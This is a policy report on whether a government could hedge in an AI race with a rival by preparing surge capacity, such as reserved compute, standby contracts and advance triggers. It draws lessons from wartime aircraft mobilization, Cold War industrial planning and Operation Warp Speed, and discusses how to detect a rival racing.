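# Surge capacity and mobilization planning as a hedge in AI competition

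## What surge capacity is and how it could serve as a hedge

Surge capacity is the ability to raise output quickly with existing factories, machines and people. Defense planners have long applied the idea to missiles and ammunition. A government worried about a rival's progress in artificial intelligence could apply it there too, by leaving development to private companies for now and paying for the means to accelerate sharply if the rival turns out to be racing. This arrangement, a surge hedge, lets the government postpone a dangerous decision, but it loses time by waiting.

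### Surge, mobilization and stockpile

Bryce Loidolt, a fellow at the US National Defense University, complains that definitions of surge vary between acquisition rules, strategy documents and academic work. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) defines it as a temporary rise in production or delivery that stops short of converting the whole civilian economy for war.

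Kyriakopoulos and Losman, in *The Economics of Mobilization in the Information Age*, describe mobilization as the movement of resources from civilian to military uses, and surge as the stage of it when extra output can come only from existing capacity. A plant that runs one eight-hour shift can add a second and a third, though each unit then costs more because machines break down more often and tired or inexperienced workers produce less. Raising output further requires new plants. In 1943 roughly 40 percent of American economic activity went to the war effort, which overtime in the factories of 1939 could not have achieved. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, expects that a long war with China would again push munitions production "far beyond surge capacity".

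A stockpile is available at once, but it runs out. Kyriakopoulos and Losman point out that stockpiles, surge capacity and good intelligence can partly replace one another. A country with full warehouses in the right places has less need to surge, and so does a country with early warning, since its factories can start before the fighting does. All three cost money in peacetime. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, describe how American defense firms shed their spare capacity after the Cold War because the Pentagon was paying for efficiency and unused plant is expensive.

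AI chips don't fit neatly into these categories. An artillery shell in a warehouse is finished output, but computing can't be stored, so any time a chip sits idle is lost. A government that stockpiles chips is therefore holding something closer to spare production capacity than to a stock of ammunition, and the chips become outdated quickly.

### Better models and more copies of them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that produces the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers against data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, such as when it answers a user or writes code. Companies do both on specialized chips in large data centers. The computing power involved is commonly called "compute", and analysts count it in chips, in arithmetic operations or in the electrical power the chips draw. The Center for a New American Security,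 a Washington think tank, argues that the more compute companies amass, the better the models they can produce (CNAS, 2026).

A surge of AI could mean a capability surge or a deployment surge. In a capability surge, a government and its companies would concentrate compute and researchers on producing a better model than any the country has. In a deployment surge, they would run many more copies of an existing model. Copying a model takes almost no resources, but running the copies takes chips and power, so a deployment surge depends mainly on getting hardware in a place secure enough for the work. A capability surge also needs hardware, but it can fail even with all of it in place, because more resources may not yield a better model on short notice.

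Much of the current lobbying in Washington concerns deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy and operators with which the government could run the most advanced models. Lehane argues that models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to field, so defenders may still be preparing for one jump in capability when the next arrives. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the machine was already in place, researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security work once the model became available. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the request, since it sells the models that such a reserve would run, but the mismatch in speed is real.

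Some tasks lie in between because they involve training but don't aim to push the frontier. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), Katherine Carroll, a US Space Force major at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers a war in which the military must keep retraining its existing models as battlefield conditions change. Carroll estimates that access to commercial chips could cut the time to retrain a critical model from weeks to days.

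The kind of surge a government wants depends on what its rival has done. If the rival is using a model about as capable as existing ones to find software flaws, the right response may be for defenders to run more copies of a good American model around the clock. Those extra copies may be of little use if the rival's model is far more capable.

### The problem the hedge answers

Outsiders can see a rival's published models and some of its data centers, but its intentions are harder to establish, and well-informed people disagree about China's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Benson Pham, a student at San Diego State University, argues the opposite in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*,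 saying that Beijing has used state policy since 2017 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental work, and that Chinese models have narrowed the gap on standard tests from years to months. Pham proposes setting up a national consortium of government and industry now. The article is an opinion piece, but the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a similar position in 2024 when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

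Racing on a mistaken reading would do harm beyond the money spent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race raises the risk of nuclear instability and undercuts AI safety research, and they doubt that the winner would fully dominate the losers. Rendall and colleagues add that the country that starts the race may lose it. They also worry that a race would raise the chance of war over Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that hurried developers would cut corners on safety and build systems that nobody controls.

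Waiting is also risky, because if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months could widen very fast. Pham gives another reason to start early, which is that large data centers in some places now wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Experts disagree about how much harm a rival's lead would do, and how soon. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly, and the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, there are years to spare, but if a lead can widen very fast, there may be less than one.

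A surge hedge is meant for a government that cannot settle these questions. The government accepts a certain, limited cost today so that it can choose later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) apply the same reasoning to regulation. They argue that governments should avoid heavy rules in the short term and build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Loidolt calls the equivalent spending on munitions an insurance policy and concedes that it will look wasteful if no crisis comes.

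For AI the premium can be large. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a data center drawing 100 megawatts earns nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. Leaving one such site empty for a year would forgo up to $2.4 billion at that rate, and operators replace the equipment every three to six years in any case. Carroll objects to stockpiling on similar grounds, since the government would buy machines that sit idle between crises while bidding against commercial customers for scarce chips. It is far cheaper for the government to let companies use the hardware and secure a right to it in an emergency, provided that right can be enforced.

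### What the state could add to a private build-out

American companies are already building AI infrastructure at a scale that few governments have matched in peacetime. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the largest US technology companies' 2026 spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and world spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion. About three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025, and Google alone held roughly a quarter of the world total.

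The sums have grown since that study came out in June. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks the companies' accounts, reported at the end of October that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects over the year. Most of that goes to AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, which is 84 percent of their total for 2024. Lehane's letter cites a May news report that the White House had approved $9 billion for the spy agencies to catch up on AI, which is about as much as the four companies spend on capital projects in four days.

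So state money would be a modest addition to AI development that is already under way, and it might not buy much extra hardware. CNAS reports that AI companies have consistently wanted to expand faster than their supply chains allow, and that chip manufacturing is becoming the limit. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Large government purchases would mostly take chips away from American companies that were about to use them.

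A government has authority that companies lack. It can speed up approval of power lines and building sites, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a better use of its efforts than subsidies to a lucrative industry. It can clear people and buildings for secret work. In an emergency, it might also direct competing firms' computing power, now spread over their own models and millions of customers, toward one purpose. No company can do that to its competitors, and it would be the biggest difference between a surge and business as usual.

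### A timing test

Whether the hedge works comes down to a comparison of durations. Let N be the time a government needs to notice the rival's push and decide to respond, G the time to gather the resources, and C the time to convert them into AI that people can use. Let H be the time before the rival's advance does serious harm, counted from the same starting point as N. The hedge works if

N + G + C < H.

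Suppose, with invented numbers, that noticing and deciding take 2 months, gathering takes 4 and conversion takes 6. The response is ready after 12 months, which is in time for a threat that matures in 18 months but too late for one that matures in 9. The table shows variations on this example.

| Case | N | G | C | Total (months) | Ready before 18? | Ready before 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
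| Starting example | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | yes | no |
| Contracts signed in advance | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | yes | no |
| Contracts and faster warning | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Slow decision | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 | no | no |
| More copies of an existing model | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | yes | yes |
| New data center at record pace | 2 | 13 | 6 | 21 | no | no |

The only real figure is the 13 months in the bottom row, which is how long OpenAI took to power up the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 24 months as the typical American time from project approval to running chips, which would bring the total to 32 months. A response that has to start with building data centers is a mobilization, and it fails against threats this close no matter how quickly the president decides. The 4 months in the starting example make sense only if the chips are already running somewhere.

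The row for more copies is encouraging, but it assumes that an existing model is good enough to blunt the threat. If it is not, the government needs a capability surge, which has a longer conversion time.

The value of saving a month also varies. Suppose officials think that a threat leaving them 9 months to respond and one leaving them 18 are equally likely. The starting example then succeeds half the time. Signing contracts in advance saves three months but doesn't change those odds. Saving one more month through quicker warning makes success certain. In practice, every term in the sum is a range, and the stages overlap, since engineers can begin work on the first chips while others are still on the way. The sum is therefore most useful for finding out which delay matters most.

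### The parts of a surge in order of use

Intelligence analysts would have to notice a change, and a president would have to act on their reports. Officials would then need technical people to tell them what to ask for. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends a reserve corps of experts who already hold security clearances.

Next the government would call on its standby contracts, which it signs and pays for in normal times so that companies deliver when asked. Where it had no contract, it could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to issue rated orders, which a company must by law accept and fill before its other orders.

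A surge would first use compute the government already held or had reserved. Federal planners published a blueprint for a *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) after pooling supercomputers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the compute would have to come from data centers busy with commercial work. Carroll's model for this is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which the military can call up airlines' planes in an emergency. Researchers would begin training or deploying models on that hardware while builders and chipmakers worked on new supply, which would arrive last. Once the effort depended on the new supply, the surge would have become a mobilization. China would be watching from the first visible step and might well speed up in response.

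## How fast past industrial mobilizations worked

New weapons factories in past American mobilizations usually took two years or more to reach full output. Existing factories increased output faster, especially where a customer had paid to enlarge them before the emergency. These episodes are good evidence about the time needed to gather resources (G in the timing test), but weaker evidence about how long engineers need to turn those resources into something better.

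### Aircraft, 1938 to 1944

American factories built fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938, civilian and military together, and delivered more than 96,000 military planes in 1944. *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the US Air Force, is the source for the figures below. Planes grew heavier during the war, so total airframe weight measures the effort better than the number of planes.

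| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 25 | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 313 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 2,576 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 9,485 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 16,045 |

In May 1940, days after Germany invaded France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, or about 4,200 a month. The military accepted 450 that month. According to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a collection of wartime statistics, monthly deliveries first passed 4,200 in August 1942, 27 months after the speech, and peaked at 9,086 in March 1944. Nearly half of the planes delivered in 1940 and 1941 were trainers, so the totals for those years overstate combat aircraft production.

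Most aircraft plants had been running little more than one shift a day, so they had room to increase output. Monthly deliveries rose from 450 in May 1940 to 838 in December, though companies were also enlarging their plants. New factories were much slower. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, no combat-plane factory authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none would reach full production before 1943. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, attributes aircraft output in the first year of the war mainly to the enlarged older plants.

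The United States had time to mobilize at this pace because other countries were doing the fighting. In 1939 Germany built 8,295 military aircraft and the United States built 2,141. American output passed Germany's in 1941, when the United States was still at peace. Britain, which was building more planes than Germany by 1940, kept fighting in the meantime. In the timing test, H was long. A country that falls behind in AI may have no ally that can hold off the rival for two years.

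### What early orders bought

The British and French governments began ordering American planes in the spring of 1938. By the outbreak of war in September 1939 they had ordered more than 1,500, mostly trainers and aging combat models. In April and May 1940 they ordered about 6,000 more combat planes. They also paid for factory extensions and faster production, committing $123 million by February 1941. American capacity to build aircraft engines grew about fourfold as a result, mostly before the US government began its own expansion in June 1940.

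The official historians cautiously suggest that this foreign money brought forward the peak of American aircraft production by as much as a year. If they are right, it was very cheap, since the British and French commitments equaled only about 3 percent of the $3.84 billion that government and industry invested in American aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. However, the Army Air Corps had to accept later deliveries of its own planes so that the Allies could buy the latest models. General Henry Arnold, its chief, judged that the additional factories were worth the delay.

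The U.S. government had also considered paying for spare capacity. In the fall of 1938, officials discussed government factories that would stand ready to build 10,000 planes a year. After the war in Europe began, Arnold proposed 20 plants at $7 million each, each able to build 1,200 planes a year. This was close to a surge hedge as this report uses the term. Congress seemed unlikely to fund it, the aircraft companies disliked the idea of government plants that might later compete with them, and the proposal mostly lapsed. Arnold's price was probably far too low, since a single engine plant in Chicago later cost $173 million.

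The Army had more hope for "educational orders", small production contracts that let companies work out the tooling for a weapon they had never made and let the Army see whether they could make it. The War Department had asked for them since 1927, but Congress didn't authorize them until June 1938 or fund them substantially until 1939. The Air Corps eventually received $14.5 million of the $34.5 million appropriated over three fiscal years, but nothing before 1940. Most of its share went to Ford, Chrysler and Hudson in 1941 to prepare them for bomber work, when the government was already signing full-scale contracts. Because these orders came so late, the aircraft program is poor evidence on whether educational orders save time.

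Cheaper preparation did little to speed mobilization. Army and Navy offices had surveyed some 20,000 plants before the war and earmarked about half of them for particular munitions. But the law required competitive bidding, so the services could not simply place orders with the plants they had chosen. By the time Congress permitted negotiated contracts, in July 1940, their lists of plants were mostly useless.

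Money alone didn't get production moving either. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 percent, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax over five years instead of 16 to 20, because they feared being left with surplus buildings if the emergency passed. Seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. In October, after the dispute had delayed contracts all summer, Congress gave the companies most of what they wanted.

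### Pledges without payment

During the Cold War, the Pentagon tried to estimate wartime production capacity in advance through its Industrial Preparedness Planning Program. The armed services sent companies a form listing weapons and parts and asked how many they could make in wartime. Participation was voluntary, and companies generally paid for the work of preparing their answers.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the program several times. *Restructuring Needed of Department of Defense Program for Planning with Private Industry* (1977) judged the companies' forecasts "generally unreliable" and concluded that the program had lost its credibility with industry. *DOD's Industrial Preparedness Program Needs National Policy To Effectively Meet Emergency Needs* (1981) found little change and described the problems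 that arise when nobody pays for a plan or expects to use it.

Sixteen of the 51 Navy planning documents that the auditors read came from contractors that had done no planning with their subcontractors. Companies tended to assume that raw materials, skilled workers and government-owned machinery would be available. Almost every ammunition item in the Army's plans had the same starting date, the fifth month of mobilization. The government's planning was no better. The Army's estimate of its monthly need for M60 machine guns fell from 4,332 in the plan for 1979 to 9 in the plan for 1981. At one Navy supply office, two planners who could each spare 30 percent of their time had to screen 286,361 items. The Air Force had stopped planning for spare parts because nobody was using the information.

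The auditors also found that factories would need 17 months or more to reach the wartime production rate for 52 percent of the 208 items in the Army's plan for 1980. Only about 24 percent of the items would reach that rate by the sixth month. Yet Pentagon guidance was to stock enough for the first six months of combat and assume that industry could take over from there.

An older method called "D to P", which the services had recently abandoned, was better suited to the problem. For each item, planners worked out how much stock would cover the time between D-Day, when fighting starts, and P-Day, when production equals consumption. The stock required is the sum of each month's shortfall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army fires 10,000 shells a month and that output climbs steadily from zero to 10,000 over 17 months. The total shortfall is half of 170,000, or 85,000 shells. A stock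 of six months' use, or 60,000 shells, would run out in the eighth month, when the factories would still be making less than half of what the army was firing.

GAO's *Overview of the Status of the Defense Industrial Base* (1985) acknowledged that the Pentagon had begun to improve its planning. Still, the earlier reviews are a warning for any government that asks AI companies how much computing power they could hand over in a crisis. A company that has not been paid to work out the answer, and has never had to prove it, will probably give an optimistic one.

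### The next scarce part

Even firms with real contracts depended on suppliers, and the aircraft program's shortages changed over time. The first was of machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. In the spring of 1941 four major engine builders were behind schedule because they lacked these tools. Martin's new bomber plant in Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by January 1942 but had only half its tools. After Pearl Harbor the government set up a common pool of tools and assigned them to factories by need, and by the end of 1942 most of the industry had enough.

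Then aluminum became the main worry. In 1940 the Air Corps had relied on estimates from the Aluminum Company of America, then the only American producer, and those made that summer turned out far too low. Some manufacturers hoarded metal that others badly needed. Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, complained in early 1942 that the Navy was still using aluminum for soda fountains and lockers. Two months later he reported that Ford could double its daily output of large engines if it could get the metal. The shortage eased in 1943, after the government began allocating steel, copper and aluminum centrally. By late that year, officials were worrying about skilled labor instead.

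Experienced managers were scarce throughout. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later, and few executives had ever run anything of that size. In March 1943 the head of the government's Aircraft Production Board blamed poor management for late deliveries, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. Both were probably partly right, but contemporaries with access to the factories could not agree on how much each mattered.

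Buildings, by contrast, were soon plentiful. In December 1942 four of the new bomber plants were working at 20 percent of capacity or less. Those plants were just starting up, but the official historians conclude that late deliveries in general came from a failure to get factories into full production, not from a shortage of factories. Measuring floor space would therefore have overstated progress.

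Officials made a similar mistake with spare parts. Under pressure from the White House to show large numbers of planes, Arnold spent the available money on complete aircraft in 1939. He expected funds for spares to follow soon, but they took more than a year. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. The same could happen in AI if a government set a target for chips and neglected the networking equipment, power supplies and engineers needed to keep them running.

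Targeting a bottleneck directly also takes time. Congress passed the Defense Production Act when the Korean War began in 1950, and the government used it to help expand the supply of basic materials. Even with that help, American aluminum output took four years to double, rising from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, according to Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

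### Settled designs

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, had the most ambitious production line of the war and one of the slowest starts. Ford meant to build the B-24 heavy bomber as it built cars, with special tooling for each part and a moving line. The plant delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Consolidated, which had designed the B-24, used more conventional methods at San Diego and delivered 1,123 in 1942 alone. By the end of 1943, San Diego had produced a total of 3,644 and Willow Run 1,315. Willow Run then overtook San Diego, and in 1944 it produced more than half as much aircraft, by weight, as all of Germany.

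Part of the delay came from Ford's inexperience with aircraft, and the company needed more help from established builders than it had expected. Changes to the bomber added to the delay. According to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, and every modification required slow, costly changes to the line. Manufacturers across the industry had asked the government to freeze its designs for this reason. The Air Corps liked the idea, but planes had to fight in deserts, in arctic cold and over the Pacific, and crews kept asking for more armor, more fuel or better radios.

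As a compromise, manufacturers mass-produced a few standard aircraft models, which were altered afterward. The Air Forces opened their first modification center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942 and used 28 in all, which employed more than 45,000 workers at their peak. The extra work was a heavy burden, but until 1944 it was the only way to keep the assembly lines moving.

Designing a new plane took longer than increasing production of an existing one. *The Production Record* gives dates for twelve major combat aircraft, from the start of design to delivery of the 500th plane. Excluding the B-17 bomber, which had unusual delays, models begun before 1939 took an average of about four and a quarter years to reach that point, and those begun later took about three. Development therefore became roughly 15 months faster during the emergency, while annual output of military planes rose sixteenfold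 between 1940 and 1944. The comparison is rough because the later group includes the B-29, a far more complicated bomber than its predecessors. The United States fought the war mostly with planes that engineers had begun to design by the summer of 1940, including eleven of these twelve.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government saved time by supporting vaccine production before it knew whether the vaccines worked. The health and defense departments launched Operation Warp Speed in 2020 and backed six vaccine candidates that used several different technologies, so that one technical failure would not stop the program. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while clinical trials were still running, and the government's contracts covered much of the risk that a vaccine would fail and its doses would be worthless. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that five of the six companies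 had started commercial-scale manufacturing by January 2021.

Even so, output fell well short of the program's goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. Craven (2021) reported that by the end of that month, the companies with authorized vaccines had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of the 200 million they had contracted to supply by the end of March. Deliveries then picked up quickly, and according to GAO, about 180.6 million doses had been distributed by March 27. Building the factories early moved most of the production ramp into the months when the trials were running anyway.

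This worked because the companies had largely settled each vaccine's formula before the big trials began. A trial could show that a vaccine was useless, but it was unlikely to change the formula the factory had to make. Willow Run had the opposite problem, since its bomber clearly worked but the design kept changing.

### Shells and interceptors

Expanding production of artillery shells takes years, even though their design is settled. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army was making about 14,000 standard 155 mm shells a month. It later set a goal of 100,000 a month by the end of 2025. By the middle of that year, output had nearly tripled to about 40,000 a month. This was a substantial increase but still far short of the target, despite strong demand and ample political attention.

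Missile interceptors are much more complicated, and the 2026 war with Iran drained American stocks of them. On June 11, about 15 weeks into the war, President Trump signed a memo under the Defense Production Act that cited "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" and directed the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to seek voluntary agreements with industry. The South China Morning Post's *Trump taps defence act to boost US weapons stockpiles* (2026) noted that it was unclear what these would add to the government's existing dealings with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX. Hegseth had said in May that concern about the stockpiles was overblown. During the war, American forces had to rely on the missiles they already had and whatever existing production lines could deliver.

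### How far this carries over to AI

In the Hamiltonian Journal, Pham describes the challenge of AGI as "identical in structure" to that of 1940 and recommends the same remedy, in which the government pays for facilities and guarantees purchases while private companies do the work. The government did provide 89 percent of the money for aircraft plants during the war. It is more doubtful that the remedy fits AI, because aircraft companies in 1940 were small, banks were wary of lending to them, and nobody knew how long the orders would last. The largest technology companies today pay for their data centers themselves.

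AI differs most obviously from earlier mobilizations in how copies are made. At Boeing's Seattle plant, a B-17 took 35,400 hours of labor in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later, partly because of practice. Copies of an AI model need no assembly line, only the chips and power to run them. Earlier mobilizations are a decent guide to supplying those. New capacity is late, suppliers' estimates are too low, and relieving one shortage exposes another.

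Frequent design changes should matter less for AI than they did at Willow Run, where Ford had to change its tooling when it changed the bomber. A company that trains a better model can usually run it on the same chips as the old one. A government could therefore sign contracts for computing power without knowing which model it would eventually run, which makes early preparation easier to justify than it was for bombers. This flexibility has limits, because some chips are better suited to training than to inference.

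Developing a better model is more like designing a new plane than building more of an existing one, and the aircraft figures there are less encouraging. Years of emergency and almost unlimited money shortened the path from first design to quantity production by less than a third. AI research may respond better to resources, since researchers can run many experiments at once on the same hardware that trains the final model. The aircraft record doesn't show whether it will, but it gives no reason to expect a capability surge to be quick.

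AI companies in 2026 also have less spare capacity than the aircraft plants of 1938, which had idle shifts. They are already short of capacity, so their position is closer to that of American carmakers in 1941. Carmakers were slow to switch to aircraft work while cars were selling well, and their smaller suppliers also preferred civilian customers. Most switched only after Pearl Harbor, when the government sharply cut civilian production. If AI companies behave similarly, a government that waits for them to volunteer their machines could wait a long time.

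Commercial spending on AI now resembles the British and French aircraft orders of 1939 and 1940, because buyers other than the U.S. government are paying to expand an industry it may later need. But the foreign buyers got their planes first, and the Air Corps had to wait. Customers who rent AI chips have a similar claim on those chips.

The foreign orders had also made up for American hesitation. The United States took no further decisive steps to rearm in the more than eight months between Germany's attack on Poland in September 1939 and its attack on France the following May, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, a third chapter of the official history. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, saw the need for a larger expansion but was in no position to press for it. Although the invasion of Poland was open and unambiguous, the United States did not act decisively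 until Germany attacked France.

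## Warning signs, the decision to surge and the people needed

A rival's acceleration in AI would be harder to see than the invasion of Poland. Officials would have to infer it from chip orders, building sites and published models, and then persuade a president to act on the inference. In the timing test, N covers these steps as well as finding people who understand the technology well enough to say what the government should ask for.

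### What outsiders can see, and when

Chip purchases are the first warning sign, since a rival needs the hardware before it can train anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would trace chips through the sales records of manufacturers and distributors, on the grounds that even classified government programs have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. A treaty could require companies to disclose these records. Without one, a government can inspect the sales of its own companies and perhaps those of its allies' companies, but it would need spies to count the chips a rival makes at home.

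Data centers are slow to build, and they are hard to hide because satellites can see both the buildings and the transmission lines that feed them. Even OpenAI's record-pace site in Abilene took more than a year, so a government that spots construction early could have about that much warning. It would still have to distinguish a data center from other large electricity users. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a site drawing 10 megawatts shows up in a utility's records, but so do smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. Sites for training frontier models are usually much bigger, which makes them easier to identify.

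A determined state could still try to hide a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so covert power may be possible. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a hidden site that replaced its chips could have about 2.6 times as much compute after two years on the same power.

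The rival might also surge without building anything. If Beijing told existing commercial data centers to drop their customers and train a single model, the buildings would look the same from above. Warning would then have to come from intercepted messages, a leak, or customers complaining that their cloud service had got worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists suppliers' documents, social media posts and news reports among the ways to find hidden data centers, and some of those might also reveal that existing ones had been redirected.

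Model releases are the most public warning sign but one of the latest, since they follow training and testing. They can also mislead. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a strong Chinese release may reflect copying more than a national push. Watching only large language models is also risky. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how China's top state-funded institutes are exploring other routes to general AI as well.

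Hiring and publications could give earlier hints. In 2022, *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown's CSET, proposed a "watchboard" that would monitor public sources for steps toward general AI, using a list of indicators and keywords. A lab that suddenly stops publishing is also a hint, but a weak one. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Institute for Progress, August 2026) that OpenAI published details of how it trained GPT-3 in 2020 and that Google published similar research in 2022. American companies now disclose very little of this, and ordinary commercial rivalry is enough to explain why. One Chinese lab going quiet would therefore prove nothing, though several going quiet in the same month would be worth a closer look.

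### False alarms and missed ones

Analysts disagree about the purpose of the same Chinese policies. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool across the economy and that AGI is not their goal. Some of the loudest warnings come from people with a commercial interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper ad in which the chief executive of Scale AI told President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Such warnings may still be true, but officials should give them less weight.

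Surging on a false alarm would be expensive. Taking over ten new 100-megawatt data centers for three months would forgo about $6 billion in revenue, based on the per-site estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It might also lead a rival to start racing, and officials would be slower to believe the next warning. Missing a real warning would delay the surge by months, which might be too long for the hedge to work.

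The choice between these risks has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the rival is racing, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the harm from failing to act on a true one. Acting is better on average when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials start with p, the probability that China is racing, at 10 percent. Then a Chinese company releases a surprisingly strong model. If that has an 80 percent chance of happening when China is racing and a 40 percent chance when it isn't, p rises only to 18 percent. Next, satellites find very large, unexplained data centers, which has a 60 percent chance of happening if China is racing and a 6 percent chance if it isn't. If the two signs are independent, p rises to 69 percent. The second sign raises p much more because it would be so unlikely if China weren't racing.

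For a minor step, such as warning contractors to get ready, a miss might do six times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then one in seven, or 14 percent, and the strong model alone justifies the step. For taking over commercial data centers, the two harms might be about equal, so the threshold is 50 percent and the government would wait for the second sign. A government that can act in stages can take small steps on weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence before taking larger ones.

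### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule, set before a crisis, that a particular observation will lead to a particular response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that federal plans for AI emergencies name such triggers. It also recommended a unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security officials, regular interviews with staff at AI companies, and drills. Fist and colleagues want thresholds and "if-then" commitments for when AI begins to automate AI research. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, estimates that Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind American ones and recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release.

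These proposals are more about dangerous AI systems than about rivals racing, but the same idea could apply to a surge. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| Stage | Trigger | What the government does | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look harder | One unexplained sign, such as a surprising model or a huge chip order | Tests the model within days, assigns satellites and analysts, asks American labs for their view | Staff time |
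| Get ready | A second sign from a separate source | Calls in cleared experts, warns contractors, checks that reserved compute works, drafts legal orders | Retainers and some disruption |
| Deploy | Evidence that the rival's AI can do serious harm soon | Runs many more copies of existing models for defense | Weeks of lost commercial computing |
| Develop | Strong evidence that the rival is concentrating its compute, or has pulled clearly ahead | Directs companies' compute toward a better model | Billions of dollars, and perhaps a race |

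Triggers mainly shorten the decision to surge, because the options are ready and officials have already debated them. They help less with noticing warning signs. Fist and colleagues would move the intelligence agencies' work on Chinese technology into one joint organization, where all analysts could see the raw reports, so that it could warn leaders when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk.

A trigger works better if officials can check whether it has been met, as they can with a number of megawatts or a test score. A trigger worded as "China is racing" would restart the argument it was supposed to settle. But a rival that learns the number can stay just below it, so a government would want several triggers and would keep some of them secret. At best, a trigger gets the decision to the president in the first week instead of the sixth month, and the president can still decide not to surge.

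### Choosing what to prepare without a forecast

Officials can use triggers to decide when to act, but they must also decide what to have ready by then, which is difficult because nobody can say which crisis will come. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from defense planning as an alternative to the usual approach, in which governments rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst on the list. Britain took the usual approach with pandemic influenza, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and was then unready for Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms.

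Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They write scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. Each class has three yes-or-no dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm, which gives eight combinations to fill. They choose scenarios for variety and ignore likelihood.
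2. They list 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a deployed model.
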